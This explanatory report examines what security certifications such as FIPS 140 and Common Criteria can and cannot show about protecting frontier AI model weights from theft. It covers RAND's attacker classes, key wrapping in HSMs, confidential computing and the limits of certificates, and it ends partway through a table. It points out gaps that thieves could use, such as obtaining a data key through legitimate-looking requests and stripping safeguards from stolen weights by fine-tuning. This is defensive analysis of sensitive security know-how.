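# What security certifications can and cannot guarantee for the protection of AI model weights

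## What must be protected, from whom, and what does a certificate say?

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its data well. The developer then saves them as a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, therefore try to keep the file secret using encryption devices, processors, cloud services and guarded buildings, many of which have some official approval.

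Such approvals come from certification regimes, in which a recognised body checks a product, facility or organisation against written requirements and issues or publishes the result. Most of these regimes are older than large AI models and were designed for bank transactions, smart cards, government records and classified papers. Whether the results apply to a weight file depends on where the file is stored, who might try to steal it and what the body checked.

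### Why one copy is enough

The largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, a common format, take up two terabytes and fit on one portable drive.

Model weights are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and, by RAND's account, needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) to run the stolen weights. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).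 The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights themselves.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen training method helps only someone who has the computing power, data and engineers to use it, whereas a stolen weight file works at once. A thief can also use the weights without the developer's restrictions. Many of a deployed model's safeguards are in the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which further training on relatively few examples removed them and left the model's abilities intact. Any monitoring on the developer's own servers does not cover a stolen copy run elsewhere.

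Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights had already leaked irretrievably. It relied on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Weights are therefore only as secure as their least guarded copy, which may be a forgotten backup on an ordinary server, however much the company spent on protecting the main store.

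The large size of model weights helps the defender a little. Copying two terabytes takes under half an hour over a ten-gigabit connection, but about 23 days over a link limited to one megabyte per second, which gives someone time to notice. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use.

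### The life of a weight file

Encryption scrambles a file so that only the holder of a key, a short secret number, can restore it. The owner then has to guard a key of perhaps 32 bytes instead of two terabytes of weights. This helps only while the file stays scrambled, so it matters at each stage of the file's life whether the weights are encrypted or in plaintext, their original readable form.

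During training, the weights are in plaintext inside the accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes this as the easier phase to control, because the weights keep changing and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. When training ends, a finished, unencrypted file is left in the developer's own storage, unless the final steps ran inside protected hardware. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the plaintext as soon as an encrypted version exists or training the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory is shielded from the operating system and the machine's administrator.

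The weights file can stay encrypted in storage ("at rest"), usually with two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a key encryption key encrypts the data key. The developer can store the encrypted data key beside the file, since it is useless alone, and keep the key encryption key in a key management system, a service that decrypts on request for anyone its policy permits. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe, reading the weights then depends on having permission rather than knowing a key. This is safer in most ways, but someone who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account may be able to change the policy and obtain the weights without ever seeing the key encryption key.

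Many key management systems keep their most important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs operations with them. Typically, a server sends the HSM an encrypted data key and gets back the decrypted key, while the master key never leaves the device. HSMs protect keys but not the models themselves. Gekker and colleagues describe HSM electronics as relatively simple and expect a comparable enclosure for a whole AI accelerator, which they call a secure weight module, to be several years from production.

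The file next travels to the machines that will serve it. It can be encrypted while it crosses the network ("in transit"), with the receiving machine getting the key only after it has shown what it is running. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* for its own products, the model provider ships an encrypted model, the hardware and software identify themselves, and a key-release service then hands over the key. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a similar design, in which only a small, reviewed loading program handles decrypted weights.

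A machine can show a remote party what it is running only if that party trusts one of the machine's components to report on the rest. Engineers call this component the root of trust. It is usually a chip, or part of one, with a signing key designed to stay inside it. The remote party has to assume that the root works correctly, because no lower-level component can check it. One common example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that records what a computer loaded at start-up and signs that record. Anyone who obtains the root's private key can forge the evidence.

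In ordinary deployments, the weights move unencrypted from the main processor's memory to the accelerator over a connection inside the server. A company can truthfully say its weights are encrypted in transit even if it encrypts them only on the network.

During inference, when the model runs to answer requests, the weights are "in use". Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this size, so the weights must be fully decrypted for the chip to compute with them. The server loads the weights into the accelerator's memory when the service starts, and they stay there unchanged through what may be millions of requests. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists who or what could read them in an unprotected system: the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several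 customers), the host's operating system, another customer, or someone with physical access.

Confidential computing is meant to keep these parties out by running the workload inside TEEs whose configuration has been verified. Jain and colleagues report that most inference runs without it. The *Benchmarking* paper describes confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips as keeping weights encrypted even in GPU memory, but Jain and colleagues write that the hardware restricts who may read the memory and leaves the contents in plaintext, because decrypting on every pass would be too slow. Under either account, the circuits that do the multiplication receive plaintext.

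A successful model is stored in more than one place. RAND considered five environments: training, research on finished models, internal use, public access over the internet, and deployment on another organisation's premises. Each may have its own copies of the model, managed by different administrators.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* supplied most of the field's vocabulary for threats. It defines five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on interviews with about thirty experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. The classes grade the operation rather than the organisation behind it, so a cheap, low-grade attack falls into a low class even when a capable state mounts it.

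| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access |
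| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

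The steps between levels are uneven, with the budget growing a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5. OC4 operations are within regular reach of the leading cyber nations, each of which RAND believes can run more than 100 a year. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, meaning people with legitimate access to the systems, keys, buildings or supply chain that protect the weights. An insider may have no budget and little hacking skill, but RAND grouped the two because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

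Each attacker class has a corresponding security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" OC1, and so on, but the wording is weaker at higher levels. SL4 should likely stop *most* OC4 operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. When RAND published the levels, it judged SL5 unattainable for the time being and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

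For each level, RAND also listed a benchmark set of measures that experts would expect to find there. Each benchmark includes the ones below it. SL1 includes encryption of stored weights, but only on a best-effort basis. SL2 adds encryption in transit and moves all keys into a key management system, but it doesn't address insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 addresses insiders by keeping the weights in a few restricted places and letting staff work with them only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds confidential computing, "when available", and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps the stored weights on a completely isolated network. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

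The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but not at all on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper benchmarks are best read as a compromise between informed people who had little public evidence, since states rarely disclose their successful operations.

RAND also catalogued 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories, with 15 vectors between them, belong to ordinary digital security:

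- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether

A fifth category holds five AI-specific vectors, and the remaining 18 fall under nontrivial access to data or networks, unauthorised physical access to systems, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence. Almost half of the 38 vectors therefore fall outside what most people would call hacking. RAND warns that strong defences against one category do not make up for weak defences against another, because many vectors are independent routes to the same file. It rated eight of the 38 as probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has planned only for criminals may never have considered them.

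Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the levels "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5), without changing their content, to distinguish them from a new set of levels for algorithmic insights.

RAND says that its benchmarks for the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues found that companies and regulators still lacked practical ways to verify compliance with AI security frameworks, including RAND's. A company's statement that it meets SL3 is therefore its own judgement, or that of a consultant it hired. The benchmarks do borrow from established government schemes. SL3 includes the requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information. SL4 requires compliance with the "High" standard of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and SL5 requires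 protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence. Anyone who wants outside evidence about the security of weights will soon be reading documents from regimes like these.

### Six kinds of assurance

In everyday speech all such documents are "certifications". The people who issue them use six different words, and the differences matter.

| Kind | Example | Who stands behind it | What it concerns |
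|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | FIPS 140 | A joint US and Canadian government programme, relying on a laboratory's tests | A cryptographic module, meaning the hardware or software that encrypts and holds keys |
| Certification | Common Criteria | A national certification body, relying on a laboratory's evaluation | A product in a stated version and configuration |
| Attestation | A signed TPM record | The machine's own hardware | The software and settings on that machine |
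| Auditor's report | SOC 2 | An accounting firm | A company's controls over a service |
| Authorisation | FedRAMP | A US federal official | The use of a cloud service for government data |
| Accreditation | ICD 705 | An accrediting official | A room or building for highly classified intelligence |

Validation and certification are the most alike. In both, a laboratory examines a product and a public body reviews the laboratory's work. FIPS 140 is a US federal standard that applies only to cryptography. Common Criteria is an international framework that can be used to evaluate anything from a smart card to an operating system against a list of security claims written for that product or type of product.

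Unlike the others, attestation doesn't involve a person examining anything at the time. A chip signs a statement about the software on its machine, and a remote computer checks the signature and compares the statement with the expected one. This can happen every time a server requests a key. Accountants also use "attestation" for something unrelated, the work behind a SOC 2 report. In that report, they give a professional opinion on whether a company designed its controls suitably and, in the fuller version, whether the controls operated over a period of months. Strictly speaking, a company doesn't pass SOC 2, and its report can contain exceptions that a SOC 2 logo on its website doesn't show.

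Authorisation and accreditation are decisions more than findings. An official reviews the evidence, including the remaining risks, and agrees that the government may put its data in a particular cloud service or its secrets in a particular room. Another official with other secrets might decide differently. It also matters who decides. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of additions to the US government's general catalogue of security controls, adapts the rules for secure rooms to AI companies and lets a company's own chief security officer do the accrediting.

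### Four questions for any certificate

*What object does it cover?* Every certification regime defines a boundary and examines what is inside it. A FIPS 140 validation covers a module within a "cryptographic boundary", and a Common Criteria certification covers a "target of evaluation". The security of a weight file can depend on many such objects, including the HSM that holds the master key, the key management service, the network encryptor, the server's processor, the accelerator and the building. A certificate for the HSM is evidence only about the HSM, so the accelerator, which holds the decrypted weights, needs separate evidence.

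A certificate records that someone tested a particular property, such as whether a device computes an encryption algorithm correctly, whether its casing would show signs of tampering, or whether managers review access lists every quarter. None of these establishes that an attacker cannot copy the weights, though each may help prevent it. Attestation, for example, can establish that a server is running exactly the program its owner approved, but that program may still contain a flaw that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore also ask for an audit of the source code and a way to confirm that the finished program was built from that code.

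Some documents state which attacker the examiners assumed, while others say little and leave the reader to infer one from the tests. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a vendor's description rather than a certificate, covers an administrator of the host machine who tries to read the protected memory, and an attacker who pulls unencrypted weights off a disk. It excludes physical attack, side channels (clues such as timing or power use that give away secrets), flaws in the model provider's own software, and a corrupt administrator of the key-release service. These exclusions matter most at the upper end of RAND's scale, where attackers have the staff for physical operations, but the corrupt administrator already appears at OC3.

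A certificate covers the particular version and settings that a laboratory examined. Customers then install updates, switch on features and connect the product to other systems, and researchers keep finding flaws. RAND gives the example of OpenSSL, a program library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Over nine years, its maintainers and others reported 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in it, and capable attackers often know of such flaws years before anyone reports them. A certificate issued early in that period could have been accurate at the time but a poor guide to the same software later. An update that fixes a flaw may also produce a version that no laboratory has examined.

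## What does a FIPS 140 validation prove about the encryption around the weights?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes FIPS 140, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules. A company that guards model weights usually encounters the standard in two places: the hardware security module (HSM) that keeps the master key, and the software library that encrypts the weight file or the connection it travels over.

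The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, it takes its details from two international standards. ISO/IEC 19790 specifies what a module must do, and ISO/IEC 24759 specifies how a laboratory tests it. *Exciting News*, a notice from the testing laboratory atsec, announced new editions of both in 2025, but FIPS 140-3 still uses the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 24759.

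The joint US and Canadian validation programme, which dates from 1995, covers sensitive but unclassified information. The US government protects classified data with other equipment, which the National Security Agency approves under its own rules.

### From algorithm test to certificate

The vendor first chooses the module boundary. It also writes a security policy, a public document that describes the module, its operators and its permitted settings.

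NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024) describes a validation process that first tests the module's algorithms by comparing their outputs with known correct answers. A library that computed AES (the standard cipher for bulk data) incorrectly would fail this test. The programme also reviews the module's source of random numbers, because an attacker may be able to guess keys that come from a predictable source.

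The vendor then hires an independent laboratory accredited by the US government. The laboratory checks the module in eleven areas, including interfaces, authentication, physical security, key management and self-tests. The test standard turns each requirement into an assertion, a statement that must be true of the module. For each assertion, it specifies the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must follow.

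In its *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024), Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes one such check on the HSM it built for its key management service. The chance that a random login attempt succeeds must be less than one in a million, and the chance that any succeeds within a minute must be less than one in 100,000. Operators of this HSM sign their commands with a private key, and AWS puts the chance of a random attempt succeeding at 2⁻¹¹². Assuming 2³² attempts a second, the chance over a minute is 60 × 2³² ÷ 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10⁻²³, which is far below the limit. But this calculation covers only guessing and doesn't apply to a thief who has stolen an operator's private key.

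NIST calls this conformance testing. It is designed to produce objective results that are consistent across laboratories, so it relies more on questions with definite answers than on the open-ended attempts to break in that a skilled attacker would make.

Finally, the laboratory sends its findings to the joint programme, whose reviewers return comments. Once the reviewers are satisfied, the programme issues a certificate and adds the module to a public database. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) website, which the agency keeps up to date, lists over 1,000 active modules and more than 5,000 validated since the programme began.

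Many certificates carry conditions. The certificate NIST issued in November 2026 for the Go programming language's cryptographic library applies only when the library runs in its approved mode, which limits it to approved algorithms and uses. Owners don't always meet such conditions. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026), a blog post, reports a sales engineer's claim that over 90 percent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs switch FIPS mode off. That is a single anonymous anecdote, but buyers can easily check the setting on their own machines.

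### What the four levels add

A certificate also gives the module a level from 1 to 4. SafeLogic, a company that sells validated modules, points out that the cryptography is equally strong at every level. The levels differ mainly in how the module identifies its operators and how it resists someone with physical access.

| FIPS level | Who may operate the module | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
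| 1 | No authentication required | Ordinary production-grade parts; the module may be pure software |
| 2 | Operators authenticate for a role, such as administrator | Seals, coatings or pick-resistant locks that leave evidence of tampering |
| 3 | Each operator authenticates as an individual | A strong enclosure that erases keys if someone opens its covers, and protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
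| 4 | Each individual uses more than one factor, such as a token and a password | Tamper detection around the whole module, plus active protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

The laboratory grades each applicable area separately, and the overall level is the lowest of these grades. FIPS 140 levels are unrelated to RAND's security levels, so a company with a Level 3 HSM may still be far from SL3.

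Unlike RAND, which defines attackers by budget, skill and time, NIST describes the FIPS 140 levels by where a module might sit, from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. The reader therefore has to infer the attacker from the tests. Level 2 seals are useful only if somebody inspects them. Level 3 covers a thief who opens the case, but not an administrator who sends the device a valid command.

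### Do laboratories test for side channels?

One of FIPS 140-3's eleven areas, "non-invasive security", covers side channels such as timing and power use. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a vendor's guide, lists side-channel testing at the higher levels as one of the standard's new features.

In practice, a module can reach Level 3 without a side-channel test. The international standard leaves each national authority to approve its own test metrics, the measurements and thresholds that decide whether a module passes. NIST released a draft of its metrics, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2021), for comment in August 2021, and the draft was still in development according to a note from January 2025. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, the change log for the programme's detailed guidance, lists no change through 20 November 2026 that introduces side-channel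 tests. The certificate for the AWS device, a Level 3 HSM, marks non-invasive security as "N/A".

ISO/IEC 17825:2024 offers a suitable test method. According to the iTeh Standards catalogue, it covers timing, power and electromagnetic leakage in Level 3 and 4 modules, sets pass and fail criteria, and aims for moderate cost. A vendor can also describe its own countermeasures under another area, "mitigation of other attacks", but according to atsec (2019), some of the defences specified there have no testable requirements. AWS's HSM is also marked "N/A" in that area.

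How much this omission matters depends on who can get near the device. A remote criminal usually can't measure the power use of an HSM in a locked data centre, but a data centre employee or an OC4 team with specialists in physical operations might. Researchers have extracted keys from validated products this way. A buyer who needs side-channel resistance has to find other evidence for it.

### Two terabytes behind a 32-byte key

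Suppose a developer encrypts a two-terabyte weight file and keeps the master key in AWS's key management service. AWS has published enough about the service for us to trace what happens.

1. The service creates the master key inside the HSM.
2. One of the developer's servers requests a data key. As AWS's *Generate data keys* explains, the service can return this key in two forms, one in plaintext and one encrypted, or "wrapped", under the master key.
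3. The server encrypts the weights with the plaintext data key, erases that key from memory, and stores the wrapped copy beside the file.
4. When another server needs to load the model, it sends the wrapped key to the service. If the key's policy permits this caller, the HSM unwraps the key and the service returns it in plaintext.
5. The server uses the data key to decrypt all two terabytes in its own memory.

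The HSM never receives the weights, which are more than 60 billion times larger than the data key. The HSM's security policy lists payloads of at most 4,096 bits (512 bytes) for wrapping keys. AWS also states that the service performs no cryptographic operations with data keys, so the weights are always encrypted outside the service.

NIST's *Certificate #4884* (2024) is therefore evidence about the master key. It defines the module boundary as the appliance's secure casing, and notes that the device holds keys only in volatile memory and erases them as soon as it detects physical tampering. AWS says on its security blog that the design prevents even its own employees from retrieving a plaintext key. The validated device protects against a thief who copies the encrypted file and its wrapped key from a forgotten backup, because the thief would still have to defeat AES or get the master key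 out of the HSM.

The protection is much weaker against a thief who can pose as an authorised caller. The HSM's only operators are AWS's own computers and authorised AWS staff. It can check that a command came from a genuine AWS front-end computer, but it doesn't authenticate the customer that computer is acting for. The service decides outside the HSM whether a particular server may use the key, by applying a policy that the customer controls. According to AWS's *generate-data-key* documentation, callers in a different AWS account can also use a key if they have permission. An intruder who has taken over the serving machine, or an employee with its credentials, can therefore obtain the data key with an ordinary request, even when every validated component is working correctly.

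The developer also can't take back a data key. AWS instructs users to erase the plaintext key after use, but the service doesn't store or track data keys, so it can't detect whether anyone kept a copy. Someone who did could decrypt the same file months later, even after the developer had withdrawn their permission or deleted the master key. The developer can encrypt the file again under a new data key, but this doesn't protect copies of the old file that have already left the developer's systems.

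After step 5, the weights are in plaintext outside the HSM's boundary, first in the server's memory and then in the accelerators. AWS's *GenerateDataKey* describes a narrower way of releasing the key. The caller supplies an attestation of what it is running, and the service returns the data key encrypted so that only that environment can decrypt it. This restricts who can receive the key, but the weights still have to be decrypted outside the HSM, and their safety then depends on the environment that decrypts them.

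The server that encrypts the weights may use a validated module of its own, typically a software library at Level 1. The Go library's certificate, for example, lists physical security as "N/A" because software has no casing. A developer could truthfully advertise "FIPS 140-3 Level 3" key protection while a Level 1 library on an ordinary server handled the data key and all the weights.

AI software vendors already include FIPS 140 cryptographic libraries in their products. For example, NVIDIA's *Introducing A New Security Baseline* describes software for running language models in US government settings that uses FIPS 140-3 modules to protect sensitive data at rest and in transit. That protection does not cover the weights while the model is running.

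Under a further caveat on the AWS certificate, common in the programme, NIST gives no assurance about the strength of keys generated elsewhere and loaded into the module. A developer that imports its own master key has to check for itself that it generated the key properly and kept no stray copies.

### Old certificates and new algorithms

The programme stopped accepting new submissions under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, in 2021. Ivezic (2026) reports in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* that the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to "historical" status on 21 September 2026. Federal agencies should not include historical modules in new purchases. The change doesn't mean that anyone found a flaw in these modules, and it doesn't affect how they work. But a company that bought its HSMs under FIPS 140-2 needs to check whether the vendor has a newer certificate and whether that certificate covers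 the model and firmware it runs.

Governments are also replacing part of the cryptography at the same time. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that computers now use to agree on keys and sign messages. NIST has standardised ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both designed to resist such a machine. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plans for the transition and supports an executive order directing federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems first.

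In the wrapped-key example, the network connection is a more urgent concern than the AES encryption of the stored weights, because a spy could record an encrypted transfer of the weights now and decrypt it when a quantum computer becomes available. How much that matters depends on whether the weights will still be valuable or dangerous by then. Quantum computers also threaten the RSA or elliptic-curve signatures that AWS's HSM uses to authenticate its operators.

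Few validated modules can move to post-quantum cryptography yet. Ryan Hurst gathered the public FIPS 140-3 records into a searchable dataset. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that 23 of the dataset's 854 records, or under 3 percent, covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA by December 2026. Of these, 17 were for software and six for HSMs, and 22 covered ML-KEM while 14 covered ML-DSA. The supply was growing quickly, though. In November alone, NIST issued six of the eight software certificates that covered ML-DSA.

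Validation can take many months. OpenSSL 3.5 added both algorithms in April 2025, but its FIPS module was not certified until November 2026, about 19 months later. A developer that needed OpenSSL's own validated module had to wait until then to protect weight transfers with ML-KEM, although a developer free to choose its own software could do so throughout that period.

After the certificate is issued, customers still have to wait for product makers to build the module into their products, test it and ship it. Some makers build OpenSSL directly into their programs, so updating the server's copy doesn't update the one in the product. The validation also lists the operating environments that the laboratory tested. Hurst notes that the same module on a different operating-system kernel is outside the tested configuration, even where the programme's rules let the vendor or user declare that it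 still works.

Delays can have mundane causes. Geomys, which maintains the Go module, reported that it couldn't submit a new version because of NIST's comments on its source of randomness. The laboratory apparently hadn't asked for data that the reviewers might require, and Geomys couldn't find the relevant test procedures in any public document.

### The validated version or the patched one?

According to 808bits, a vendor that finds a security flaw in a validated module can either ship the repair and drop off the validated list for a year or more, or keep selling the validated version with the known flaw. Customers whose contracts require an active certificate push the vendor towards the second option. In 2019, Yubico had fixed the firmware of a flawed security key but could not send out replacements until NIST had certified the new version.

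*Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, an August 2026 essay on Hurst's website, Unmitigated Risk, tries to measure the effect. Of 415 validated modules, 324 (78 percent) had no publicly recorded update after their first validation. This is limited evidence, because some of the modules may have been only a few months old, others may have needed no repair, and the figure doesn't count how many contained a known flaw. It does suggest that validated code seldom changes. Meanwhile, researchers and attackers keep searching that code for mistakes, increasingly with the help of AI.

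Hurst thinks the cryptography itself almost never breaks. The weak points are the programs around it that read commands and firmware files. These are often written in C, where a malformed input can let an attacker run code, and some are outside the module boundary. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* gives the example of U-Boot, which starts up many embedded devices. Several validated products rely on it, in some cases to check that their firmware is genuine, and the security company Binarly found flaws in how it handles such checks. Hurst, who advises Binarly, adds that customers can rarely tell from the certification record whether a product has these flaws, because vendors modify U-Boot and give it their own version numbers.

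NIST has tried to reduce the conflict. Its manual provides several ways to update a validation without a full resubmission, including one for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Peter Hesse, a reader of Hurst's essay, suggests that NIST go further by rerunning its existing automated algorithm tests after every repair and publishing how out of date each certificate is. The rest of the examination would still be slow because it depends on documents and human reviewers.

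The right choice for an AI company depends partly on its customers. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they use cryptography to protect sensitive information, and a company that handles such information for them must usually do the same. A company storing its own weights for its own use has more freedom. If a serious flaw in its encryption library becomes public, installing the fix protects the weights better than staying on the validated version. The company could then ask the vendor when the fixed version will be validated.

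### The case for keeping the regime

None of the critics quoted here wants to abolish FIPS 140. According to NIST's manual, before the programme existed each government office had to evaluate encryption products itself, without common requirements, and vendors had to support each evaluation separately. Few buyers can tell good cryptography from bad by inspection, because data encrypted with either looks like noise. 808bits, in an article otherwise about the programme's failures, credits it with eliminating a generation of "snake-oil" products and calls "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum for buyers.

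That minimum is useful for weights. An engineer who writes a new cipher for the weight store, or makes a subtle error in implementing a standard one, may produce a file that looks secure but isn't. The algorithm tests catch many such errors, and the list of approved algorithms excludes home-made ciphers. Approval doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is sound. NIST once approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that many experts suspect contains a deliberate weakness. Even so, far fewer people would have checked an unvalidated private design for mistakes.

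The regime also encourages companies to separate keys from the machines that use them. Hurst cites a Microsoft signing key stolen by the group Storm-0558. The key had leaked from its isolated environment into an engineering environment that the attackers later compromised, and they used it to break into customers' email accounts. Hurst finds it much harder to imagine this happening to a key that cannot leave an HSM. The same reasoning applies to the master key in the weight example, but not to the data key, which has to leave the HSM before anyone can use the weights.

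## What does a Common Criteria certificate prove, and against how strong an attacker?

A Common Criteria evaluation includes attempts to break into the product, unlike the conformance testing behind FIPS 140. The standard is ISO/IEC 15408, and a companion methodology, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), sets out the minimum work a laboratory must do.

A Common Criteria certificate means a laboratory examined one version of a product, accepted certain assumptions about its operating environment, and found no way to defeat its claimed protections with less than a given amount of effort. The vendor has a large say in the claims and the assumptions. Even at the top grade, that effort is far less than a state could put into stealing a frontier model.

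### What the vendor decides

The laboratory examines a "target of evaluation", the exact product, version and configuration that the certificate will cover. This may be only part of what the customer buys. For example, Common Criteria's official list, *Certified Products*, includes a Qualcomm security processor inside the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone chip. The certificate covers that processor but not the rest of the chip.

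The vendor describes the product in a document called the security target, which sets out the threats the product should counter, the assumptions about how customers will use it, and the requirements it meets. The requirements come from standard catalogues (atsec, *Developer intro to CC*, 2024). Functional requirements concern what the product does, such as checking passwords, encrypting data or keeping a log. Assurance requirements concern how closely the laboratory looks, including how much design documentation it reads and how hard it tries to break the product.

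Some assurance requirements cover the vendor's own premises. In a sample record from the methodology, evaluators judge whether the perimeter fence is high enough and note an emergency exit missing from the vendor's list. These checks assess how well the product is protected during development and provide no evidence about the security of the data centre where a customer installs it.

A vendor can write its security target from scratch or base it on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. Profiles make certificates easier to compare because all products that follow the same profile must meet the same core requirements.

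The evaluators accept the assumptions in a security target and don't test whether a particular customer's site satisfies them. For example, the international protection profile for network devices (version 2.2e, 2020) assumes that the device is physically protected and that its administrators are trustworthy, and it doesn't require the device to withstand a malicious administrator. A security target that follows the profile includes the same assumptions. A router's certificate on this basis therefore isn't evidence that the router would stop a corrupt network engineer from redirecting a copy of the weights.

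Assumptions also remove attacks from the evaluation. If the evaluation assumes that only authorised users can reach the product, evaluators may set aside attacks that involve tampering with it. In another example from the Common Criteria methodology, an attack that needs two weeks of undetected access counts as infeasible because the site is regularly patrolled. An AI company that buys the product has to restrict access and patrol the site itself, and neither measure keeps out the people who work there.

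Buyers can at least read the assumptions, because a certificate must come with a certification report and the security target, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*.

### Seven levels of scrutiny and five grades of attack

Vendors normally pick one of seven packages of assurance requirements, called evaluation assurance levels (EALs). iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026) describes them as running from "functionally tested" (EAL1) to "formally verified and tested" (EAL7). At EAL7, the vendor has to support its design with mathematical proofs. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the vendor added individual requirements to the package.

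The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme warns that a higher level doesn't necessarily mean better security, only that someone verified the claims more extensively. The official list has an EAL7+ certificate for a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. That function is simple enough to verify in great detail, while a general-purpose operating system would be far harder to verify that way. The exact version of a product also matters. On the same list, one version of Microsoft SQL Server 2022 received an EAL4+ certificate in September 2023, and a later version received EAL2+ in May 2024.

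The most useful detail for anyone guarding weights is the grade for one particular assurance requirement, vulnerability analysis, which Common Criteria abbreviates to AVA_VAN.

| Grade | How evaluators look for flaws | Attacker the product must resist | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Search public sources | Basic | EAL1 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also analyse the vendor's documents, without a fixed plan | Basic | EAL2 and EAL3 |
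| AVA_VAN.3 | Concentrate on areas that looked doubtful earlier in the evaluation | Enhanced-Basic | EAL4 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Work through all the design evidence by a planned method | Moderate | EAL5 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Use the same planned method, assuming a stronger attacker | High | EAL6 and EAL7 |

Vendors can raise this grade without raising the overall EAL. Several STMicroelectronics TPMs have EAL4+ certificates with AVA_VAN.5, so their evaluators assumed a stronger attacker than they would for a plain EAL5 product.

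### How evaluators score an attack

"Basic" and "High" are ranges of a point total that Common Criteria calls attack potential. For each attack that might work, evaluators score what it requires under five headings and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find, develop and mount the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 13 for four, 17 for six, 19 for longer |
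| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several distinct fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if shared under confidentiality agreements, 7 if limited to particular teams, 11 if limited to a few individuals |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for less than a day, 4 for less than a month, 10 for a month or more |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several kinds of bespoke equipment |

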